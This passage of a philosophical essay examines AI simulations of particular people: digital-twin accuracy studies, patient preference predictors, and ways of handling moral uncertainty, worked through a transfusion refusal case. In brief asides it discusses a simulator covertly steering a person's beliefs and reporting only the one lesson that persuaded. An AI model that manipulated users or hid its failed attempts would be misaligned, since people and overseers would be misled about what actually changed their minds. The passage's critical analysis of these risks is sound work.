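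This argument seems right, and it applies more strongly to a simulation. A video service can influence what its users watch, but they also have jobs and friends. The simulator may control everything Fred sees and hears.

Kanwal and Tran would limit a system's influence by comparing a person's preferences with those they would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or lessons from a human tutor. The system must not move someone too far from the baseline in one step or in total. The comparison could reveal that a simulator had quietly slanted Fred's schooling, since his views would drift from those he would have formed with an ordinary teacher.

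But choosing the baseline is difficult. The frightened man would stay frightened if left alone, so if that is the baseline, a large improvement could exceed the limit. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when a person's present course involves addiction or violence.

They also want people to endorse the whole course of events afterwards, but they judge this by people's final preferences, which the system has helped to form. The limit on influence is more valuable because it uses a comparison from outside that process, though they don't specify how large the limit should be.

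### A pupil who can't leave

In the trials, a single message with relevant evidence had most of the effect of a conversation, and the researchers detected little added effect from rapport. A simulator could therefore start correcting a belief with one written message, which outsiders can check, rather than years of private tuition, which would give it far more chances to steer the person's beliefs.

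The trials stopped after a few rounds whether or not people had given in, and most people kept some of their belief. A simulator could go on until the man agrees that his soup is safe, or restart him with a different lesson each time he doesn't. Suppose each lesson has a 5% chance of persuading him through some quirk of wording. The chance that at least one of a hundred such lessons works is 1 − 0.95^100, or over 99%. His agreement means almost nothing if the simulator reports only the lesson that worked, so the simulator would have to report the failures too.

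Participants could also leave early. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 18 of 354 people left the full argument, and 3 of 367 left the group that read a single message. As a check, Costello and colleagues counted everyone who left as having kept their original belief. A simulator could follow the same rule if it let the man end the lesson.

Those who stayed then returned to their ordinary lives. It was meaningful that their beliefs were still weaker two months later, because they had had time to talk to friends and read other sources. If the simulated man were given friends and a doctor as well, the simulator would also have to produce the doctor's answers. If it is wrong about the soup, the doctor will probably be wrong too, and the man could ask fifty times, as Brooks did, without learning anything.

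He needs someone whose answers don't come from the simulator, such as a real doctor or another developer's system. The simulator could also show the actual man the message that changed his copy's mind, and he could say whether it convinces him. His illness may keep him from being convinced, so his rejecting the message wouldn't prove it wrong. But he could stop reading or ask his own doctor about it.

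## Language models that imitate particular people

Researchers and companies now use language models to answer questions the way particular people would, and they have done this for thousands of real people. They often call the result a digital twin. Nobody can yet simulate a person in enough detail to teach the simulation chemistry, as the example of the man who fears his neighbours would require.

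The simplest way to make a language model imitate a particular person is to put information about them into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. This may be a few demographic facts, a long questionnaire or the transcript of an interview. The model itself doesn't change and can imitate somebody else a moment later. Fine-tuning changes the model by continuing its training on text by or about the person. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) mentions a model that was fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings and gave answers to new questions that were convincingly similar to his own.

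A third method first builds a profile of the person's values. *ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, politics, trust and similar subjects. The program turns 232 of a person's answers into a life story. It then makes three separate predictions of the person's answer to a new question, based on their reasoning, their emotions and their habits, and combines them. In a test on 100 people, the best version chose the right answer 50.4% of the time, compared with 19.4% for random guessing and 43.7% when the same model read the raw answers. Most of the benefit came from the first hundred or so answers. The model can also invent or distort details when it writes the story.

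### A thousand interviews

In the best-known study of this kind, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then took a personality test, played economic games for real money, took part in five psychology experiments and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, because people don't always give the same answer twice and an imitation can hardly be expected to match them better than they match themselves.

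The original result, as *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports it, was that the imitations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own. Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. It matched the survey answers this often:

| Information in the prompt | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
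| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| *The person's own answers two weeks later* | *79.5%* |

Always picking the most common answer would have matched 59.3%, so demographic facts added almost nothing. The interview clearly helped, sometimes because it contained the answer and sometimes because the model could infer it. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

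By the measure used in 2024, the best imitation now scores 72.8 / 79.5, or about 92%, while always picking the most common answer would score 75%. Several of the researchers founded or own part of companies that simulate people, although they designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results. They used the *Twin-2K-500* dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, and invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and luxury goods. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the digital twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model that knew nothing about the person and 0.629 for random answers.

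Peng and colleagues also measured how well the twins' answers distinguished one person from another. For each of 164 outcomes, they calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones. The average was about 0.20. Equally accurate answers can differ in how well they distinguish people. If two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7, and a model gives both of them a 3, it is off by one point each time. A model that answers 3 and 5 is also off by one each time, but it correctly gives the higher rating to the person who feels less in control.

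The results differ partly because the studies asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues mostly predicted answers to standard questions about subjects that the interviews and surveys had covered, while Peng and colleagues put people in new situations. Newer models didn't fix the twins' weaker performance in the second study. Simulating someone to learn what they would choose under conditions they have never faced is closer to what Peng and colleagues tested, so their lower figures seem the better guide.

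A simulation can also have a low average error and still fail to imitate anyone in particular. Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the model's generic answers than to the people they were supposed to represent. Park and colleagues got the opposite result using an interview and a survey. Their imitations agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models still stayed close to typical scores on personality questionnaires. This does little harm when the person has typical views, but an imitation of someone with an unusual conviction is likely to lose some of that conviction.

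### What the person would say if informed

These studies all score an imitation by whether it matches what the person says now. A perfect imitation of someone who is 80% sure of a conspiracy theory would also give it a probability of 80%. If good evidence would bring that person down to 50%, an imitation that gave 50% would be closer to their considered view but would score worse. High accuracy on present answers is therefore no evidence that a model can find considered values.

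A simulator could instead ask the model what the person would think after learning more. Testing this requires people who have learned more, which is easy to arrange when the amount of information is small. Researchers could use a model to imitate each conspiracy believer in the chatbot trials, predict the person's rating after the conversation, and compare it with the rating the person gave. They would also need a control group to make sure the model was predicting the effect of the evidence and not just ordinary changes of mind.

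Park and colleagues' five experiments are a rough substitute. Each changed something about a situation, such as whether a harm seemed intentional, and measured how people's reactions changed. Given an interview and a survey, the imitations predicted well which changes would matter most (a correlation of 0.92, though across only five experiments), but they exaggerated the size of the effects by a median factor of 4.9. Part of the reason is that the usual measure divides an effect by the spread of the answers, and the simulated people were too similar to one another. If models exaggerate the effect of new information in the same way, a simulated Fred would change his mind about his grandfather's box too easily.

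Longer periods are harder to test. Researchers could build an imitation from an interview with someone at twenty and compare its predictions with the same person at forty. But that person may have changed because of events such as a divorce, and won't necessarily be wiser. Nobody can check a prediction of what Fred would want after fifty years of careful study, because that Fred doesn't exist. The remaining evidence would be indirect: the model's record over shorter periods, whether imitations built in different ways agree, and whether the real Fred finds the imitation's reasons convincing. A good record over short periods is useful, but the model may still predict badly over long ones.

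### Corrections that nobody ordered

An imitation can also correct a person's beliefs without anyone asking it to. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai had language models play many different people, and asked these simulated people to estimate obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. Most gave exactly the right answer, 660 degrees Celsius. Aher and her co-authors called this the "hyper-accuracy distortion". Earlier models didn't seem to have it, and they suspected that training models to be truthful had caused it.

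Recent models still perform too well when told to imitate less capable people. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared language models with 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren on reading comprehension tests. The children answered about 69% of the questions correctly. Six models, told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might make mistakes, got between 96% and 99% right. The more capable models tended to be less realistic, and even random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the children's. It helped to let the model take only a few points from the text and answer from those alone, instead of just telling it to act limited. However, the models were imitating a typical pupil rather than a particular child.

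Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, found a kind of correction that is harder to notice. They told models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families to play people who had never heard of certain obscure products, chemicals and organisations. With two of the models, the researchers asked the simulated people whether they knew of these things, and they always said no. Yet the simulated people rated real items with a good record about 0.3 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than invented items with similar names, and rated household chemicals with a poor record 0.57 points lower than invented ones. The models' knowledge seems to have influenced the ratings.

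Lee and colleagues had no real people for comparison, and someone who has never heard of psyllium husk might still prefer it to the invented "Psyllyer humb" because it sounds more real. But the result is a good reason not to check for this problem by asking the simulated person what they know.

Models can make the people they imitate too rational as well as too knowledgeable. Peng and colleagues' twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly, and they didn't show the human tendency to change a choice when someone adds an irrelevant option. They showed a well-known bias toward default options in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because descriptions of the classic experiment were in the model's training data. In Park and colleagues' economic games, the imitations favored the choices that earn the most money more than real people did, and basing them on two-hour interviews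 didn't reduce this.

The imitations are also too consistent. In Park and colleagues' survey, the average correlation between real people's answers to different questions was 0.12. It was 0.36 for imitations that used demographic facts and 0.21 for those that also used interviews and surveys. Real people hold many opinions that don't fit together neatly, and the model makes some of them more consistent. This would spoil a test of reflective stability, which might find few conflicts among someone's values because the model had already removed them.

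A simulation that is better informed and more consistent than the original person can mislead researchers about what that person wants, even if it seems a welcome idealisation. Suppose a smoker thinks that "light" cigarettes are harmless. A model with more accurate information might answer, in his name, that he plans to quit. A researcher would then conclude that he wants to quit, although he has never seen a reason to. Perhaps he would want to if he knew the facts, but nobody asked that question, and the researcher can't tell from the answer that the model changed his belief. The model may also correct this belief and leave others alone, so the result is neither the man as he is nor a fully informed version of him.

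Peng and colleagues suggest that it may be more useful to treat twins as "well-informed advisors" than as copies. In this role they resemble Railton's adviser, Lonnie-Plus, but he knew everything about Lonnie, while the twins have far more information about the world than about the person they advise. Their advice also reflects some of the base model's own values.

### Whether false beliefs survive

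In the studies above, models left out the ignorance of the people they imitated. Models are somewhat better at reproducing false beliefs that many people share. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, used surveys in which 1,571 people in the United States and South Korea rated false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. The researchers gave language models information about each person's demographics, attitudes and acquaintances, and asked for the same ratings. The models' ratings matched the real ones modestly well.

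But the models were wrong about how such beliefs work. They linked believing a claim to sharing it much more closely than people do. They also gave too much weight to attitudes and habits, such as trust in science, and very little to the people someone talks to. A simulation might therefore leave out a strange idea that a woman who trusts science picked up from her brother, or give a man who distrusts science several false beliefs he doesn't hold.

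*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models not yet trained to be assistants can reproduce many typical human errors, but usually make them less often than people do. The researchers are exploring the use of a second model to estimate how likely someone with a given background is to know a fact, and then including the fact in the answer with that probability. This could give a simulated crowd the right amount of ignorance, but it is less useful for simulating one person. The real Fred either knows a fact or doesn't, but if people like him have a 30% chance of knowing it, the simulated Fred will know it in 30% of the runs.

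So models may remove a false belief, weaken it or exaggerate its connection with other things, depending on the kind of belief. None of these studies tested private delusions. If the man who fears his neighbours had mentioned the poison in his interview, a model could probably repeat it when asked about soup. It might do worse on questions the interview hadn't covered, such as whether he would accept a lift from the neighbours. Peng and colleagues' twins were more inclined than their human counterparts to believe that people are fair and can be trusted, so a twin of this man might refuse the soup but accept the lift.

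### Predicting what a patient would choose

In one proposed use of these imitations, such errors could affect whether a patient lives or dies. Doctors sometimes have to treat a person who can no longer make decisions and has left no instructions. In many places relatives must then follow the principle of substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that this means first working out what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if they had been able to decide. Relatives often get this wrong. Earp and colleagues report that when it is medically unclear which treatment is best, relatives do only slightly better than chance.

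In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments, then predict a patient's preferences from the answers of people similar in age, education, religion and so on. Critics objected that this treats patients as members of a group and ignores their own reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version, the P4, a language model that would be fine-tuned on the patient's emails, social media posts, medical records and, ideally, answers to questions about treatment.

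They give the example of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey might show that most young women like her would refuse it, while her own writing might suggest that she would accept it.

Nobody has finished and tested the full system. A simpler prototype, which used other methods, was right up to 70.6% of the time, making it about as accurate as relatives or more so. Two of the P4's critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, helped to develop the prototype. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, find this encouraging. They also cite the 85% from Park and colleagues' study as an accuracy that approaches people's own consistency. But that 85% was measured relative to people's consistency, so the actual accuracy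 was lower.

Suppose a woman once wrote to her sister that she never wanted to be on a ventilator, because nobody ever comes off one. Years later she has severe pneumonia, can't communicate, and would probably need a ventilator for about a week. Her reason was mistaken, since many patients come off ventilators. A P4 might rely on her message without accounting for the mistake, and predict that she would refuse. Or, because language models are trained on a lot of text about patients who recovered, it might predict that she would agree, without indicating that the prediction disregards her reason.

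The counterfactual question gives some guidance. If she could decide, a doctor would first explain that she would probably need the ventilator for only a week, so the P4 should predict what she would say after that explanation. This is different from replacing her belief, because she might not have believed the doctor, or might have had other reasons to refuse, such as a horror of depending on machines.

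Earp and colleagues want the P4 to reflect the values and preferences patients held when they could last decide for themselves. That aim favours reading her message as evidence of what she cared about, which may have been not spending the rest of her life on a machine. They also discuss a stricter view, which they associate with the philosopher Stephen John, that such decisions should rest only on reasons, values and evidence that the patient took into account or would have. On this view, the explanation can count if she generally listened to doctors. If she had distrusted them all her life, it may not, and her refusal would stand despite resting on a mistake.

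Starke and Jox doubt that a P4 could follow a patient's personal reasoning at all, because they think that takes knowing the person well. In the message to the sister, for example, the woman's remark about ventilators may have been her real reason or just something she said to end an argument, and her sister is more likely than a P4 to know which. Earp and colleagues reply that whether a P4 could follow her reasoning depends on what one means by understanding, and that people don't always reach their preferences by reasoning. This is fair, but it doesn't help much here, because what to do about the woman's mistake depends on whether it was her real reason.

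Another critic, Nathaniel Sharadin, points out that small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's answer. The model might predict that a patient would refuse "a ventilator" but not "a ventilator for a week". Earp and colleagues accept that developers would have to test for this, and note that how a question is phrased also influences people.

The safest design would predict her decision twice, once from her beliefs as she stated them and once as if she had heard the doctor's explanation, and would show her relatives the message. If both predictions were refusals, her mistake would probably make no difference. If they differed, her relatives would know that the decision depended on it. Making both predictions is easier when the message is in a prompt, because someone can remove it and run the model again. Fine-tuning mixes the message's influence with that of everything else she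 wrote.

Earp and colleagues concede that nobody can fully check such predictions, because the patient may die, and one who recovers may have changed. They suggest that the best available test is to give hypothetical treatment choices to people who can still decide for themselves, and compare their answers with the P4's predictions. Researchers could extend this by asking each person twice, before and after a doctor explains the treatment, and scoring both predictions. Overall accuracy could easily hide errors about patients with misconceptions. If 5% of patients have a misconception that would change their choice, a P4 that gets all of them wrong loses only five percentage points of accuracy.

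An explanation wouldn't help if the man who fears his neighbours had written that the nurses were working for them. Substituted judgment is based on the time when he could last decide for himself. If his illness had already left him without legal capacity, the P4 should give more weight to what he wrote before he lost it. Somebody would have to judge when he lost capacity before the model could be trained, which may be hard because delusions don't always begin on a particular day.

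Some commentators have suggested using the P4 earlier, to draft instructions that people could read and correct while they are still well. Earp and colleagues welcome the idea. It can't help people who never make a draft, but the woman in the example could have shown hers to her doctor and learned that most of what she feared about ventilators wasn't true. She might still have refused one, and then the doctors would have known that her refusal didn't depend on those false beliefs.

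## Deciding when it is unclear which moral beliefs are mistaken

In Yudkowsky's example, al-Qaeda programmers plan to follow the advice they would give an atheist. Their problem is harder than resolving doubt about a plain fact, because the moral beliefs they would use to look for their mistake may themselves be mistaken. A simulator has a similar problem when it can't tell whether the person it simulates or its own designers are wrong about morality.

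Yudkowsky also gives a simpler case, about a man called Dennis who thinks he ought to own the world. Yudkowsky will take advice on whom the machine should serve, but he deletes the adviser's own name before reading it. Dennis can't recommend himself, and nobody else has a reason to recommend him. The argument about the programmers removes each side's creed from its advice in the same way. That leaves only advice that both sides can accept, such as knowing more, thinking longer and consulting everyone. Each side has as much reason to follow this advice as to give it.

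The programmers can't get an atheist to agree to consult only Muslims, so they settle for consulting the whole world. Because only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they also ask for a medium-distance extrapolation, even if people's present selves raise muddled objections to it. Neither side knows how to handle longer distances, so they leave that decision to people's medium-distance selves. Neither side can arrange the result, and in that sense neither could call the procedure rigged.

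Critics can answer that the choice of procedure already favours some moralities. Yudkowsky would start with the humans alive today and let them decide whether chimpanzees should become citizens. Someone who thinks chimpanzees have an equal claim would object that the chimpanzees get no vote. The procedure also rules out from the start the view that a sacred text settles right and wrong, whatever people would conclude on reflection. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He prefers to start with a collective procedure because it could later give every individual their own wish, whereas a machine that began with separate individuals could never return to a collective procedure. That is a good practical reason, but a libertarian who objects to collective votes would still have to win one before individuals could decide for themselves.

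Another critic might refuse to follow the advice he would give the terrorists. He would like them to consult all of humanity, but he would rather consult people he admires, such as Nobel Prize winners, because he trusts his own judgment and not the terrorists'. The best reply is that he doesn't know which of his moral beliefs are mistaken, so he doesn't have to pretend to be ignorant. His uncertainty gives him a reason to allow for being wrong, but the argument supports hedging better than neutrality because it doesn't show that everyone's judgment is equally good.

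### Whether there are moral facts to supply

Suppose a woman refuses blood transfusions in writing before an operation because she believes God forbids them. She also greatly overestimates their danger. During the operation she loses so much blood that she will probably die without a transfusion, and her doctors ask an AI to simulate what she would want.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, and one of those truths is that the woman ought to accept the blood, then "knew more" seems to include knowing it. The simulator could correct her just as it corrected Fred about the diamond. Anti-realists deny that such truths exist. If they are right, teaching the simulated woman that she ought to accept the blood replaces her values with someone else's. Philosophers haven't settled which view is right, so it is unclear whether the change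 would correct a mistake or replace her values.

Yudkowsky tried to design the extrapolation so that it wouldn't depend on whether there is a correct moral theory to discover. He thinks it quite unlikely that a single grand theory exists, and expects that people will have to decide the answers to many moral questions rather than discover them. But if some moral argument were so compelling that every open-minded person had to accept it, extrapolating people's values would reveal it without anyone programming it in. This works only for moral facts that people would accept on reflection, so it would miss a fact that a perfectly consistent Caligula could reflect on forever without accepting.

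His own view of morality is hard to classify. *The Meaning of Right* approaches the word "should" by asking how a certain cognitive algorithm feels from the inside. On a view like this, moral claims can be true, but their truth is tied to how human minds judge. The machine then has no separate list of moral facts to add to the woman's beliefs, so it must work out her judgments first.

According to a simple form of non-cognitivism, "taking blood is wrong" expresses a desire, so she has no moral belief to correct. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out in *Metaethical Implications*, a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), that this theory has trouble explaining moral doubt. Someone can be nearly certain that an act is slightly wrong, or half convinced that it is terribly wrong. A desire doesn't seem to have enough structure to represent both how sure they are and how wrong they think the act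 is. This is a problem for any simulator designed to hedge, because hedging requires making sense of being 20% sure of a moral view.

### Three policies for correction

The most modest policy is for the simulator to correct only mistakes about non-moral facts. It would tell the simulated woman how safe transfusions are and leave her religion alone. This policy suits people whose values are sound, but it would not correct a slaveholder who is right about every non-moral fact and thinks slavery is permissible.

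Correcting moral beliefs too would help with the slaveholder, provided that moral facts exist and the simulator represents them correctly. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to such facts existing and, if they do, a 60% probability to its view about blood being right. The probability that its correction is right is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. That probability would be much higher for slavery, so correcting moral beliefs is more defensible where the simulator has strong grounds for its view.

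The simulator needs less moral knowledge if it judges the woman's beliefs by her own standards. If she thinks people should test religious teachings for themselves, the simulator can show her the evidence and see whether she keeps her belief. If she thinks faith must never depend on evidence, the simulator has to leave the belief in place. Anti-realists will find this policy natural, but realists will worry that it preserves mistaken beliefs whenever the person's standards are mistaken too.

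The first policy is harder to apply than it looks. "God forbids transfusions" is a claim about what God wants, so it seems to be a factual belief that the simulator may correct. But it is also her whole reason for thinking transfusions wrong. If the simulator treats the claim as factual and false, she loses her reason to refuse, although the policy was supposed to leave her moral beliefs alone. If it treats the claim as moral, it has to leave the claim alone, even if she would abandon it after learning that a translator had misread one verse.

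People can't always tell whether their own beliefs are moral or factual. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal if it is a person, but isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, which is a factual question, or about what makes something a person in the moral sense. A simulator that corrects only her non-moral beliefs would settle her doubt in the first case and leave it in the second, but it couldn't tell which case it was in.

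They use Sophie to argue that people should handle moral and factual uncertainty in the same way. Otherwise she might have to work hard to find out which kind of doubt she has before she could order dinner, which seems bizarre. This is convincing for Sophie's own decision, because both kinds of doubt are hers, but it doesn't follow that someone else may settle both for her.

### The transfusion in numbers

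If moral uncertainty works like factual uncertainty, the simulator can weigh moral views the way people weigh risks. One objection is that moral truths, if there are any, couldn't have been otherwise, so it makes no sense to give them probabilities. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that the thousandth digit of π couldn't have been otherwise either, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7.

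Their rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is a number for how strongly a moral view counts for it or, if negative, against it. To find the expected value, the simulator multiplies each view's number by how probable it thinks that view is (its credence) and adds up the results.

In the woman's case, the views differ over which version of her speaks for her. The numbers are only illustrative:

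| Who speaks for her | Credence | Respect the refusal | Transfuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman as she is | 0.5 | +10 | −40 |
| The woman with correct medical beliefs | 0.3 | +10 | −40 |
| The woman with revised religious beliefs too | 0.2 | −50 | +10 |

Learning that transfusions are safe doesn't change her mind, because her main reason was religious. The expected values are:

Respecting the refusal: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2

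Transfusing: 0.5 × (−40) + 0.3 × (−40) + 0.2 × 10 = −30

Respecting the refusal is better, though its value is negative because there is a one in five chance that she dies for a belief she should have lost. With these stakes, the simulator should transfuse only if the credence in the third view exceeds about 45%.

Two simpler rules, following the view with the highest credence and choosing the option most likely to be permissible, give the same answer here. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use a dinner order to show how these rules can give different answers. Kira is 40% sure that only human welfare matters, 30% sure that pigs matter too but clams don't, 10% sure that clams matter as well, and 20% sure that eating pork is forbidden. On her most likely view, she should order the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Linguine with clams is the dish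 most likely to be permissible, at 50%. If she also considers how much is at stake on each view, she will probably order the lentil curry, which isn't seriously wrong on any of them.

The first of the simpler rules also depends on how one counts views. If the simulator distinguished three equally likely versions of the first view and two of the second, each version of the first would have a credence of about 0.17 and each version of the second 0.15. The third view would then have the highest credence, at 0.2, and the simulator would give her the blood although it was still 80% sure that this was wrong.

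Neither simple rule can choose an option that is second best on every view, though such an option is often the sensible choice. Suppose the surgeons could collect some of the blood she is losing and return it to her. She would be uneasy about this but wouldn't think it forbidden, and it might not save her. If it is worth +5 on the first two views and −10 on the third, its expected value is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = +2, which is higher than that of either original option.

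### Comparing what is at stake

With only the two original options, the verdict depends heavily on the size of the third view's numbers. The first two views together favour respecting the refusal by 0.8 × 50 = 40, and the third favours transfusing by 0.2 × 60 = 12. The verdict would reverse if the third view's stakes were more than about 3.3 times as high (40 / 12). If they were 4 times as high, for example, its numbers would be −200 and +40, and the totals would be −32 for respecting the refusal and −24 for transfusing.

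It is hard to say which set of numbers is right, because a moral view may fix only the proportions between its own numbers. We can find these proportions by asking how the view compares gambles. If it treats a guaranteed outcome as being as good as an even chance of a better one or a worse one, the value of the guaranteed outcome is halfway between the other two. Multiplying all the view's numbers by 4 doesn't change any of these answers, just as measuring a room in feet instead of metres doesn't change its size. Some philosophers conclude that comparing stakes between moral views is meaningless.

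MacAskill and colleagues reply that we make such comparisons all the time. For example, we understand what it means to say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now finds it outrageous. Comparison is easiest when two views disagree about a single issue. If one person thinks only human welfare counts and another thinks animal welfare counts too, we can assume that a human life is worth the same to both.

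The simulator could therefore compare the versions of the woman by asking each about something her religion has little bearing on, such as a month of severe pain, and measuring everything else against that. This would work well for the first two versions, which differ only in their medical beliefs. It would be less reliable for the third, because someone who loses her faith may also come to see pain differently.

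If no comparison is possible, MacAskill and his co-authors would rescale the views so that each one's numbers are equally spread out, which gives every view equal influence. With only the two original options, this amounts to adding up credences, so the refusal wins by 0.8 to 0.2 however large the third view's numbers were. They don't think equal spread shows how views really compare, because it never lets one view have more at stake than another. Suppose 100 people are worth 100 on both views about animals, and 800 animals are worth another 400 on one of them. If the simulator rescaled that view's total from 500 to 100, the 100 people would be worth only 20 on it, although people were originally worth the same on both views.

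Jennifer Carr has proposed avoiding the problem by spreading credence over moral hypotheses smaller than full theories. The simulator might then directly estimate the probability that a transfusion would be 50 points worse than respecting the refusal. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* objects that someone must still justify the comparisons between these hypotheses. That seems right, since the simulator would need a reason to choose 50 rather than 200.

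An unlikely view can also dominate the decision if its stakes are high enough. Suppose the simulator gave a probability of one in a thousand to the view that a transfusion would deprive the woman of eternal life, and scored that loss at −1,000,000. That view would lower the transfusion's expected score by 1,000. But someone else could add an equally unlikely god who punishes people for refusing medicine, which would count in favor of the transfusion.

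The option of returning the woman's own blood makes the decision less sensitive to these comparisons. With the numbers above, it remains the best of the three options if the third view's stakes are anywhere from half to nine times the original figures. A simulator that can't settle how views compare should therefore look for further options before trying to make the numbers more precise.

### A parliament of moral views

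Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the credence one gives it. In the woman's case, the three views would have 50, 30 and 20 delegates. These delegates are imaginary, unlike those in the parliament described earlier, who were simulated versions of one person. Bostrom called his proposal a kind of metaphor and admitted that it leaves a lot open.

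Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates negotiate and then vote while believing that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. The belief in a lottery gives even a large majority a reason to compromise.

If the delegates vote on the two original options, there seems to be an 80% chance of respecting the refusal and a 20% chance of a transfusion. For the 80 delegates, this gamble is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, so they would prefer to return her own blood, which they value at +5. For the other 20, the gamble is worth 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 10 = −38, so they would also prefer to return her blood, which they value at −10. All 100 can therefore agree on that option. This agreement doesn't require comparing the two groups' numbers, and it would still hold if either group's numbers were multiplied by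 4.

A view also can't gain influence in this parliament just by claiming enormous stakes. But if delegates vote on one pair of options at a time, their votes can go round in a circle. If three equally likely views rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Putting every decision of a lifetime into one vote would avoid this, but that vote would be impossibly complicated. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) uses bargaining theory to make the idea of a parliament more precise.

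Someone still has to decide how many delegates each view gets. A designer who thought religion was obviously false might give the third view 90 of them, and the negotiations would then do little to protect the woman. The simulator may also be unsure whether to use a parliament or expected choiceworthiness, and it could be just as unsure about any rule for choosing between them.

### Keeping options open, or taking her refusal as final

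When humanity's future choices are unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants his machine to keep options open and wait for people to decide. This fits his preference for vetoes over commands, and it is good advice when waiting does little harm. If the woman were likely to wake up within an hour and could safely go without blood until then, her doctors should wait and ask her.

If the woman can't wait, keeping options open seems to favour the transfusion, because she can only change her mind about religion if she survives. But she may care most about never having taken blood, and a transfusion would permanently close that option. The rule is therefore less neutral than it sounds, because counting her future choices as more important than this one already favours the third view.

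Her doctors could also treat the written refusal as final, without asking the AI to weigh anything. Under expected choiceworthiness, her refusal is one consideration that others can outweigh. Someone could overrule her by raising the third view's stakes from 1 to 4, and it would be hard to prove them wrong. A firm rule of deference removes the temptation to adjust the stakes, and the doctors can apply it without knowing whether there are moral facts.

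Deference isn't neutral either, since on the third view she would die because of a mistake. It also works badly when a refusal rests on a plain factual error, as Fred's choice of box A did. If she had refused only because she thought transfusions usually kill people, honoring her refusal would defeat her purpose of staying alive.

Her doctors could have dealt with that possibility by correcting her medical beliefs before the operation and asking her again. If she still refused, her case would have matched the second row of the table, and there would have been no need to simulate her. The only remaining reason to overrule her would have been that her religion was mistaken, and she could have disputed that while she was awake.
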